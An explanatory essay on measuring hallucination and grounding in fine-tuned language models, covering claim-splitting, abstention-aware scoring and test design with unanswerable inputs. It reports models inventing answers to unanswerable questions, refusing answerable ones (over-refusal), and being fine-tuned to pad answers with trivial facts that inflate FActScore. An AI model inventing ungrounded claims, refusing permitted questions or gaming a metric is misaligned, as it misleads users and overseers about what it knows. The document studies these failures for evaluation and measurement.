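# Measuring hallucination and grounding in fine-tuned language models, and the case for putting grounding before style

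## What grounding means for a fine-tuned model

Grounding is the relation between a statement in a language model's answer and a text that supports it. It matters when people want an answer based on particular documents, such as a summary of a financial report or a reply drawn from a company's manuals. Those documents are the answer's *source*. A *claim* is one statement in the answer that a reader can check separately. A claim is *grounded* if the source supports it and *ungrounded* otherwise, whether or not the claim is true.

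Companies often adapt a general model to such work by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning turns the *starting model* into the *fine-tuned model*. It reliably changes the tone and layout of answers, but it is much less reliable at making their claims grounded because of what the training measures.

### What the training measures

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives a probability to each token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps. For a passage of three tokens:

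$$P_\theta(x_1, x_2, x_3) = P_\theta(x_1) \times P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \times P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, a program picks the next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, and at that stage it continues documents more readily than it answers questions. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

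Supervised fine-tuning turns this into answering. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer, and adjust the parameters so that the tokens of that answer become more probable. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gives the standard quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's next-token probability, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t^*$ is token number $t$ of the example answer, and $N$ is the number of tokens that count. Every token has the same weight, although some carry far more of the knowledge than others. The formula has no term for truth and none for support.

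Suppose the example answers all contain a line like "Revenue: £2.1 billion". The label, the colon and the pound sign recur in every example, so the model soon gives them high probability, but the digits change each time. If the figure is in the prompt, copying it lowers the loss. If it is neither in the prompt nor in what the model retains from earlier training, the model can learn little more than that some plausible number belongs there.

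Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, describe this as two intertwined signals, because an example answer both teaches how to respond and requires particular facts. Where the model lacks the facts, they argue, training rewards "valid-looking answers under uncertainty". They also checked how often a model lacks the facts in a public set of crowd-written conversations. For each claim that needed knowledge, they asked a starting model of 4 billion parameters five questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About a fifth of the claims failed even this undemanding test.

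Putting a source in the prompt helps only if the example answers stick to it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied BBC articles in which each article's "summary" was the journalist's introductory sentence. Those sentences often contained true information that the rest of the article lacked. Training on such pairs rewards a model for adding facts that aren't in the text it was given.

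Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning changes beyond the form of a model's answers. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, which only selects a format for talking to users. In its favour, a thousand well-chosen examples can turn a starting model into a capable assistant, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning mostly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" and "capabilities", which has made it easy to attack. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong because small sets of examples improve scores on chat benchmarks but don't always help on harder tasks, and heavier training after the first stage raises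 reasoning ability a good deal.

The case for testing grounding separately requires only that models learn form with little training, which Lambert grants, and not the strong version of the claim. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites an earlier finding that format and style level off after as few as a hundred examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. A well-formatted answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything else.

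*Preference tuning*, which usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, works on whole answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the common version, developers train a reward model that gives each answer a score $r$, fitted so that

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. An invented figure costs the answer something only if the person comparing noticed it and minded it more than everything else on the page. Labellers who check each answer against its source would penalise inventions, and the method allows for that, but nothing in the formula requires it.

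*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preference models that favour length, bulleted lists and specialist vocabulary even where these add nothing. The data is part of the cause. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and preference tuning amplifies even a slight skew.

### The Leeds example

An invented example shows what these pressures can produce. A company's results contain three sentences:

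> Sales rose 12% on the year. The Leeds plant closed in March. The board proposed no dividend.

A fine-tuned model has learned a template with five fields. Answer A fills all of them:

- Revenue: £3.3 billion
- Growth: 12%
- Sites: Leeds plant closed in March
- Dividend: none
- Outlook: management expects continued growth

Answer B is plain:

> Sales rose 12% and the Leeds plant closed in March. The excerpt gives no revenue figure.

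Answer A has perfect form but makes two ungrounded claims, the revenue figure and the outlook, in fields for which the source has no information. Answer B makes no ungrounded claims. Its last sentence is a correct claim about the source itself. But B ignores the template and omits the dividend, which the source does cover.

### Support and truth

Most people would call the £3.3 billion a *hallucination*, meaning an invented or unsupported statement presented as fact. But the word covers two tests. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works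 on general knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

Liu and colleagues trace how the term "hallucination" became ambiguous. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and work on summarization also defined it relative to an input text. As models began to answer from memory, the meaning widened to falsehood in general.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), which compares automated labels with human ones, gives the two tests as formulas. Let $a$ be an answer, $\text{claims}(a)$ the set of claims in it, and $R$ the reference text. $R \models c$ means that $R$ gives enough evidence for claim $c$, $R \not\models c$ that it does not, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts $c$. $F$ is the set of specific, checkable claims that are false. $\exists$ means "there is at least one", $\in$ means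 "belonging to", and $\lor$ means "or". The bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1, meaning a hallucination, when the statement in brackets is true, and 0 otherwise.

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models c\big]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists c \in \text{claims}(a) : c \in F \ \lor\ R \models \neg c\big]$$

Under $y_{\text{faith}}$, the grounding criterion, an answer fails if the reference does not support any one of its claims. Under $y_{\text{fact}}$, the truth criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable falsehood, such as a wrong date or name. Everything turns on the gap between "not supported" and "contradicted". Quiz questions about the capital of France and the colour of a clear sky show where it opens:

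| Reference | Answer | Grounding criterion | Truth criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Paris | passes | passes |
| Paris | Lyon | fails | fails |
| Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | fails | fails |
| Blue | Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean | fails | passes |

In the last row, the truth and grounding criteria give different results because the detail is true but the reference does not contain it. The same would happen in the Leeds example if the company's revenue really were £3.3 billion and its managers really did expect growth. Answer A would then pass the truth criterion but still fail the grounding criterion, because the three sentences of the source would still not support it. A tester can check grounding by reading those three sentences, but would have to find the company's accounts to check truth.

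An answer can also be grounded but false. If "12%" is a misprint in the source and sales really rose 2%, both answers are wrong even though they are fully grounded, because grounding depends only on whether the source supports the answer.

Valjakka and colleagues use a set of short reference answers, like those in the table, as $R$. If $R$ is a document instead, $y_{\text{faith}}$ works unchanged, but $y_{\text{fact}}$ can mark true answers as wrong. Its contradiction clause counts any conflict with $R$ as an error, which is harmless when $R$ is a vetted answer key. But if $R$ is the misprinted document, an answer giving the true figure of 2% would fail the truth criterion because it contradicts the document. A tester who wants to measure only truth has to drop that clause.

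Each formula gives the whole answer one label, so an answer with one bad claim among fifty gets the same 1 as an answer that is entirely invented. An answer of "I am not sure" passes both formulas because it claims nothing about Paris or the sky. Neither formula penalizes omissions, so the dividend missing from B does not count against it here.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez and colleagues divided ungrounded statements into two kinds, based on where their material comes from. An *intrinsic* hallucination takes terms from the source and misrepresents them, while an *extrinsic* one adds something a reader could not infer from the source. Paraphrases and sound inferences do not count as either kind.

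One of their articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary included the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the article mentions no Nigel. A third system, a fine-tuned GPT model, dated the election to 2016, which is also extrinsic, although correct. The journalist's own summary included the date too, and training on such pairs of articles and summaries encourages this kind of addition.

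Maynez and colleagues call a true addition of this sort a *factual hallucination*. These were rare in their sample, where over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. At that rate, a tester loses little by treating "absent from the source" as "false". But the systems were far weaker than current ones, and the figure is out of date. The shortcut becomes less accurate as models retain more about the world.

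Later writers mostly call a hallucination intrinsic if the source contradicts the claim ($R \models \neg c$) and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In the Leeds example, "sales fell 12%" would then be an intrinsic hallucination, and the £3.3 billion is an extrinsic one. Some cases change category under this definition. The phrase about Khan misuses the article's terms without strictly contradicting the article, so two labellers with different handbooks could label it differently.

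*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, redefines extrinsic hallucination again, as output inconsistent with the model's *training data*. Under this definition, an answer that faithfully repeats an error from that data is factually wrong but not a hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) avoids the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" and sorts hallucinations into "faithfulness" and "factuality" types instead. A published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

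### Which criterion fits which task

Grounding is usually the right criterion for summaries and for questions about a document, because people read a summary as a report of what the document contains. In an earnings example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them. This is an error because it contradicts the article, regardless of any outside knowledge. Adding a true fact that isn't in the document is also a problem. A model that supplies a revenue figure from memory may be right this year and out of date the next, and the answer will look the same either way.

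Maynez and colleagues argued instead that additions to a summary are acceptable if they are true and improve it, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Their position is reasonable for general readers, but harder to defend when someone will act on a figure or has to trace it. It also means testing takes more work, because each addition has to be checked against sources other than the original text.

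The truth criterion fits questions that a model answers from memory. These questions have an answer key but no source document, and a key that contains only the word "Paris" is not meant to list every fact the answer may include. The grounding criterion would therefore penalise correct elaboration. Valjakka and colleagues criticise the grounding criterion only in this setting and accept it for summaries and for answers from retrieved documents.

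Some tasks mix the two, for instance when a model searches a collection of documents and also draws on memory. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers state a *conflict policy*, a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict. In their example, a question presents Freedonia as a real place on the American east coast, while a retrieved page identifies it as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. If the policy ranks retrieved pages above the question, a model that names a capital has hallucinated. Testers have to choose the policy before labelling because it can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination.

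The Leeds task is a question about a document, so the document must support the answer. Answer A fails because the document doesn't support its revenue figure or its outlook, and it would still fail if the company's accounts confirmed both.

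## Choosing test inputs, including ones with no answer

Answer A's inventions showed up only because the Leeds results lack two facts that the template has fields for, a revenue figure and a forecast. If the source had included both, the same model might have copied them correctly, and the test would not have shown how the model handles missing facts. So a tester has to deliberately include inputs with missing facts.

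### Building the test set

Every test input should be new to the model. If the fine-tuning examples included a company's March results, the model may reproduce those figures from memory without using the source. It is safer to hold back whole documents from fine-tuning, and whole companies where there are enough of them. Holding back individual questions isn't enough, because two questions about the same report share most of their facts.

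Some of the held-back sources should contain the answer and some should not. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable inputs.

Some unanswerable inputs are more likely than others to draw a made-up answer. If the source is a set of company results, a question about the weather in Leeds is a poor test because nothing in the source looks like an answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) uses harder inputs, pairing each question with documents that resemble the ones containing the answer but don't contain it.

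The most revealing test for a model that has learned a template is probably an otherwise normal document with one fact missing. The tester deletes the fact from a complete source, along with anything that would let a reader infer it. Without "Sales rose 12% on the year", the Leeds source still looks like a set of results, but any percentage the model gives under Growth is invented. The dividend would be a worse fact to delete, because "Dividend: none" could mean that the company paid nothing or that the source doesn't mention a dividend. The tester couldn't tell an invention from an *abstention*, an answer that the fact is unknown or not in the source.

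The tester also has to choose between real and made-up documents. DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, the slides for Song and colleagues' paper, gives an example with real facts. The question is where Barack Obama was born, and the documents give his date of birth, his mother's age and his move to Indonesia, but no birthplace. The answer "Hawaii" is true but ungrounded. Real documents like these show whether a model fills gaps from memory. With made-up documents, the model can't answer from memory, so any specific answer to an unanswerable question is invented, and a program can score the answers. A model that will work on real documents needs to be tested on at least some real ones.

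### Two studies with very different results

Roig (2026), of the AI company Kamiwaza, used made-up documents on a very large scale in the paper *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so the database held the right answer to every question that had one. Some questions asked for a fact stated in a single document. Others had no answer because they asked about entities that appear nowhere in the collection, or about optional fields that a given document leaves out.

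The study covered 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Roig gave them collections of 32,000 tokens and, where a model could take them, 128,000 and 200,000. Each model ran at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the program chooses the next token. At 0, it always chooses the most probable one. Roig ran every combination eight times, for a total of 172 billion tokens.

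These are some of the results at 32,000 tokens, with each score taken at the temperature that suited the model best:

| Model | Facts found | Unanswerable questions given an invented answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72% | 1.19% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08% | 26.51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B are about equally good at finding facts, but the Llama model invented answers to nearly half the questions that had none. The median model did so for about a quarter of them. GLM and Llama would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

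Roig concludes that finding facts and refraining from inventing them are distinct, weakly correlated abilities. That seems right as a warning, but the two aren't fully independent in this data. All seven models that invented answers less than 10% of the time also found more than 90% of the facts, and the seven worst at finding facts all invented answers about 40% of the time or more. A low score for finding facts therefore suggests that a model also invents answers often, but a model with a high score may do so too.

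Some models made things up far more often when the input was longer. GLM 4.6 did so 7% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 70% of the time at 200,000, so test inputs should be as long as the ones the model will get in use.

Four months later, in *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models on a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, cut to lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models answered 5,760 questions that each asked for a fact the text never gives about an entity, and they never made up an answer.

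The two sets of models hardly overlap in age or type. Roig ran the experiments around the end of 2025 on open-weight models, while Eliav's five included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Improvements in the models could explain much of the gap, especially since Roig's best model was already close to 1%.

The probes also differ. In Eliav's encyclopedia, every entity in a category has the same fixed list of attributes. A fact missing for one guild is presumably missing for all of them, so the text contains no example of what an answer would look like. In Roig's collection, one document may omit an optional field that other documents fill in, which gives the model examples to imitate. That is much closer to the situation of a fine-tuned model with a template. However, Roig's invention rate combines the omitted fields with the non-existent entities, so it doesn't show how much the omitted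 fields contributed.

Scoring may also be part of the explanation. Eliav counted any refusal on an absent-fact probe as correct, so a model that refused every question would get full marks. Something similar happened with long inputs on other probes, which stated a falsehood and asked the model to confirm it, for instance that a star is 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text gives 412 thousand. Claude Haiku refused none of these at 2,000 tokens but 89.6% at 128,000, although the correct figure was in the text. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because with short inputs the models rarely refused, found nearly every fact and still invented nothing.

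The wording of the prompt could also matter, particularly if only one of the studies told its models they could decline. Neither paper prints its prompt, so this is a guess.

Finally, the 5,760 responses are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only 120 questions. Eliav wrote 20 absent-fact questions for each of six lengths and put them to several models in four layouts, three times each. If a model gives no invented answer to 120 independent questions, its true rate of invented answers could still be as high as about 2.5% (at 95% confidence). The result is good news about current models, but it doesn't justify leaving unanswerable inputs out of a test, especially for a model whose fine-tuning may have changed how it handles them.

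### How abstentions change the rate

If a model can abstain, its hallucination rate depends on which questions are in the denominator. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its 30 wrong answers are 30% of all the questions, 33% of the 90 it answered, and 75% of the 40 it didn't get right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives real counts for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer from memory. The last three columns below work out the rates for each:

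| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong, of those not right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini, though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Rankings by the other rates also depend on the denominator. The example model does better than gpt-5-thinking-mini if the denominator is the questions answered, but much worse if it is the questions not answered correctly.

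The company Artificial Analysis uses that last denominator for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The models get no documents or tools, and an instruction says that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The test therefore measures truth and not grounding. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the two main figures are:

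$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Those make up more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, which puts its hallucination rate by this definition at about 57%. As a model answers more questions correctly, this rate is calculated over fewer questions, and those that remain are the hardest.

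The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting. In third place, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't know the answers to many expert questions, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining most of them. (These figures aren't comparable with those from the original version, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.)

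A test report should give the counts of right, wrong and abstained responses, so that a reader can work out any of the rates. It should give these counts separately for answerable and unanswerable inputs, because otherwise a tester could lower the hallucination rate just by changing the proportion of each.

### Charging for wrong answers

Plain accuracy gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that is unsure can only gain by guessing. The research paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule to fix this. The tester picks a confidence threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering gains points on average exactly when

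$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t.$$

At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The model with 60 right and 30 wrong scores $60 - 3 \times 30 = -30$. A more cautious model with 50 right, 5 wrong and 45 abstentions scores $50 - 3 \times 5 = +35$, although its accuracy is ten percentage points lower.

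The ranking depends on the threshold. The two models tie when a wrong answer loses 0.4 points, a threshold of about 0.29. Below that, the model that guesses more scores higher. For figures in a financial summary, a tester might decide that one invented number does as much harm as nine correct ones do good, which means a threshold of 0.9. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, a threshold of 0.5.

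The paper also recommends stating the penalty in the prompt. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls this an *open rubric*. An open rubric shows whether a model can adjust its guessing to the penalty. It is less informative about a model whose users will never mention one, so the tester should also run the model with its everyday prompt.

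Kalai and colleagues also show that judging models only by accuracy could lead a developer to reject a useful fix. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy fell.

Under this rule, though, the best possible score on an unanswerable input is 0, so a correct refusal earns no points. A model that refuses everything also scores 0 overall. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth out of 36 when AA-Omniscience came out.

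### Refusing too much

Song and colleagues measure refusals directly. They label each question as answerable or unanswerable from the documents supplied with it, and count two kinds of error: *over-responsiveness*, which is answering when the documents lack the answer, and *excessive refusal*, which is refusing when they contain it. Here is an invented result for 100 inputs:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
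| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 answerable inputs | 45 | 15 |
| 40 unanswerable inputs | 5 | 35 |

Of the model's 50 refusals, 35 were right, so the *precision* of its refusals is 70%. It refused 35 of the 40 inputs it should have refused, so the *recall* is 87.5%. The usual way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ is the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. The F1 for refusals is 78%. The same calculation for answering gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 82%. The *grounded-refusal score* is the average of the two F1 scores, 80%.

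A model that always answers or always refuses scores above zero on this measure, but not high. On the ASQA test set, which has 610 answerable questions and 338 unanswerable ones, always answering scores 39.15 and always refusing scores 26.28. On QAMPARI, where 705 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, always answering scores 22.78 and always refusing scores 41.35. A tester should calculate both baselines for the test set before interpreting a model's score.

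The most relevant result for fine-tuning comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues removed all the unanswerable questions from their training data. They trained two small Llama models by preference tuning, with and without those questions, and tested them on ASQA:

| Model | Training data | Questions answered | Grounded-refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | answerable only | 100% | 39.15 |
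| Llama 2 7B | with refusals | 65.30% | 66.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | answerable only | 100% | 39.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | with refusals | 56.43% | 65.49 |

Without examples of refusal, both models answered every question, including the third or so that had no answer in the documents. A score for correct answers would not have revealed this. For Llama 3 8B, that score was slightly higher in the version that never refused.

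A model can just as easily fail in the opposite way, by declining questions that the documents answer. Llama 3 8B, given two worked examples in the prompt instead of being trained, answered only 1.48% of the ASQA questions, although the documents contained an answer to 64% of them.

The grounded-refusal score works less well for templates, because Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one of the wanted claims. The Leeds task is answerable by that standard, since the source covers three of the five fields. Answer A would count as a correct decision to answer, and its invented revenue figure wouldn't affect the score. A tester with a template should therefore label each field as answerable or not and score it as a separate input.

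### Asking more than once

Because token choice is usually partly random, the same model can abstain on a question in one run and invent an answer in the next. If a model invents a figure for some input one time in five, a single run has only a 20% chance of showing the problem, while eight runs have an 83% chance of showing it at least once.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully solve this. At that setting, one model in Roig's study invented answers 24.01% of the time on one server and 21.63% on another of the same type. A temperature of 0 also doesn't reliably reduce invention. A higher temperature gave a lower rate in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware that Roig tried. The tester should use the temperature the model will run at once deployed.

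Jackson and colleagues ran their test only once per model, after finding that the overall score barely changed across ten repetitions. With 6,000 questions, the random differences mostly cancel out. They will cancel less in a company's test set of 100 or 200 documents, and a stable average can still hide inputs on which the model invents something every few runs. It makes sense to report both the average rate and the share of inputs on which the model invented something in at least one run.

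Repetition can't make up for having too few questions, as Eliav's 120 questions show, or for changing the questions between conditions. In Eliav's study, Gemini Flash seemed to get better at finding facts in one layout, going from 90% to 100% as the text grew from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but each length had its own questions. The improvement disappeared on 20 fixed questions that Eliav repeated at every length.

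## Computing the ungrounded-claim rate

Once the model has answered the test inputs, the tester needs a number that compares one set of answers with another. The *ungrounded-claim rate* is the share of an answer's checkable claims that the source doesn't support. If an answer makes $C$ checkable claims and the source supports $S$ of them, the rate is

$$\frac{C-S}{C} = 1 - \frac{S}{C}$$

$C$ and $S$ depend on how the tester splits the answer into claims, which claims they drop and where they look for evidence, so two testers can get very different rates from the same answers.

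Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements each containing one piece of information) and paid people to check every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is $S/C$, and a model's score is the average across its biographies, excluding refusals. The version of ChatGPT available then scored 58.3%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

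Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable facts, but most other text doesn't. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts the method to answers that also contain advice, opinion and examples. It keeps only verifiable claims and also measures how much the answer covers.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A language model now usually splits each answer into claims, and these claims rarely misstate the answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split out of 15 answers and found only one misstatement. Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder.

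Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that there is no natural place to stop splitting a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but it also contains "California exists". The same answer can therefore get different ungrounded-claim rates depending on how it is split. In the Leeds example, answer A has five claims, one for each field, and two are ungrounded, so its rate is 40%. If the splitter turns the line about Leeds into three claims (that the company had a plant there, that it closed, and that this happened in March), A has two ungrounded claims out of seven, or 29%. If the splitter instead divides the invented outlook into three, A has four out of seven, or 57%.

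Very fine splitting also rewards padding. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, fine-tuned a small Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious facts, such as that a footballer is a professional player, and another version to repeat itself. They then scored both with FActScore, and again after filtering the claims:

| Model | FActScore | FActScore after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
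| Mistral before this training | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned to write obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Fine-tuned to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |

The filter never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. Among the sets of claims that meet this rule, it keeps the one with the greatest total weight. Each claim $c$ has weight $-\log P(c \mid H)$, where $H$ is a list of things true of nearly anyone, such as "this person exists". An obvious claim has a probability near 1, so its weight is near 0. Fine-tuning on long, repetitive example answers could teach a model to pad, though few developers would intend this. A tester should at least remove duplicate claims and compare the number of claims per answer before and after fine-tuning.

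Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is checked as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. Their method stores a core statement (France has a population of 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The core and each qualifier are counted separately, and the checker marks the wrong ones.

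With the largest Qwen model, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. The average difference was 9.0 points for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which does not use qualifiers. The improvement is small, and the comparison somewhat favours methods that use fine units, because the human scores were based on atomic facts.

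Splitting can also lose a claim. If an answer states that sales rose 12% because the Leeds plant closed, a splitter might produce "sales rose 12%" and "the Leeds plant closed". The source supports both, but the invented causal link is no longer there to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer found a real case in a sentence claiming that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Someone could confirm the win and the reputation without confirming that the win solidified the reputation. *VeriFact*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, treats missing relations as a main weakness of these methods and adds a step that looks for incomplete and missing facts.

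The splitter might even correct an error. If the correct figure for sales growth was 12%, but the answer said 21% and the splitter wrote 12%, the answer would get credit for a figure it never gave. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns about this kind of change. The splitting prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) offers a simple safeguard by requiring every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in at least one of the resulting facts, with nothing added. A program could check the numbers and names.

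It is less clear that splitting a single claim into smaller parts makes judging it more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports no consistent gain in accuracy from dividing claims into two to four facts each, which takes two to four times as much computation. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped on one dataset when each part had its own matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered the score on another. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes/no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

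These results don't undermine the ungrounded-claim rate, but they suggest splitting answers into fewer, larger claims. Some splitting is still necessary because an answer can be partly right. A reasonable rule for most documents is one event or state per claim, with its dates and conditions attached. For a template, this usually means one claim per field.

### Making each claim understandable on its own

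Once split off, "Growth: 12%" is too vague to check, because it could refer to sales, profit or staff numbers. The splitter has to rewrite it as "The company's sales rose 12% on the year". In a template, the missing words come from the field's definition, so the tester should write down the definitions first. If "Growth" means profit growth, the source doesn't support A's 12% either, and A's ungrounded-claim rate rises from 40% to 60%.

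Song, Kim and Iyyer deal with missing context by giving the splitter up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after it. This usually works, though 13 of the 410 claims in the hand check above made no sense without the surrounding text.

A claim can also look complete but lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. Given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker could find Smith opposing regulation of AI and mark the claim false. They propose writing the fullest version of the claim, finding evidence separately for the short and full versions, and comparing the verdicts. The missing context does harm if the verdicts differ.

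Sometimes the verdicts agree for the wrong reason. A page about a different Miller, who designs buildings, could support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", even though the claim was shortened from a sentence about the architect of an immigration policy. This is unlikely within a single document, but a collection of company reports contains many plants, dividends and growth figures, so each claim needs to name its company and period.

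The opposite mistake is to add context that the answer doesn't contain. Metropolitansky and Larson put inferred words in square brackets, so a checker can tell them apart from the model's own words.

### Dropping what nobody can check

Some sentences, such as metaphors and advice, make no claim that evidence could settle, and they count as hallucinations unless they are removed first. Song, Kim and Iyyer keep claims that describe "a single event or state" in the real world. They found about 2.3 such claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when it wrote stories.

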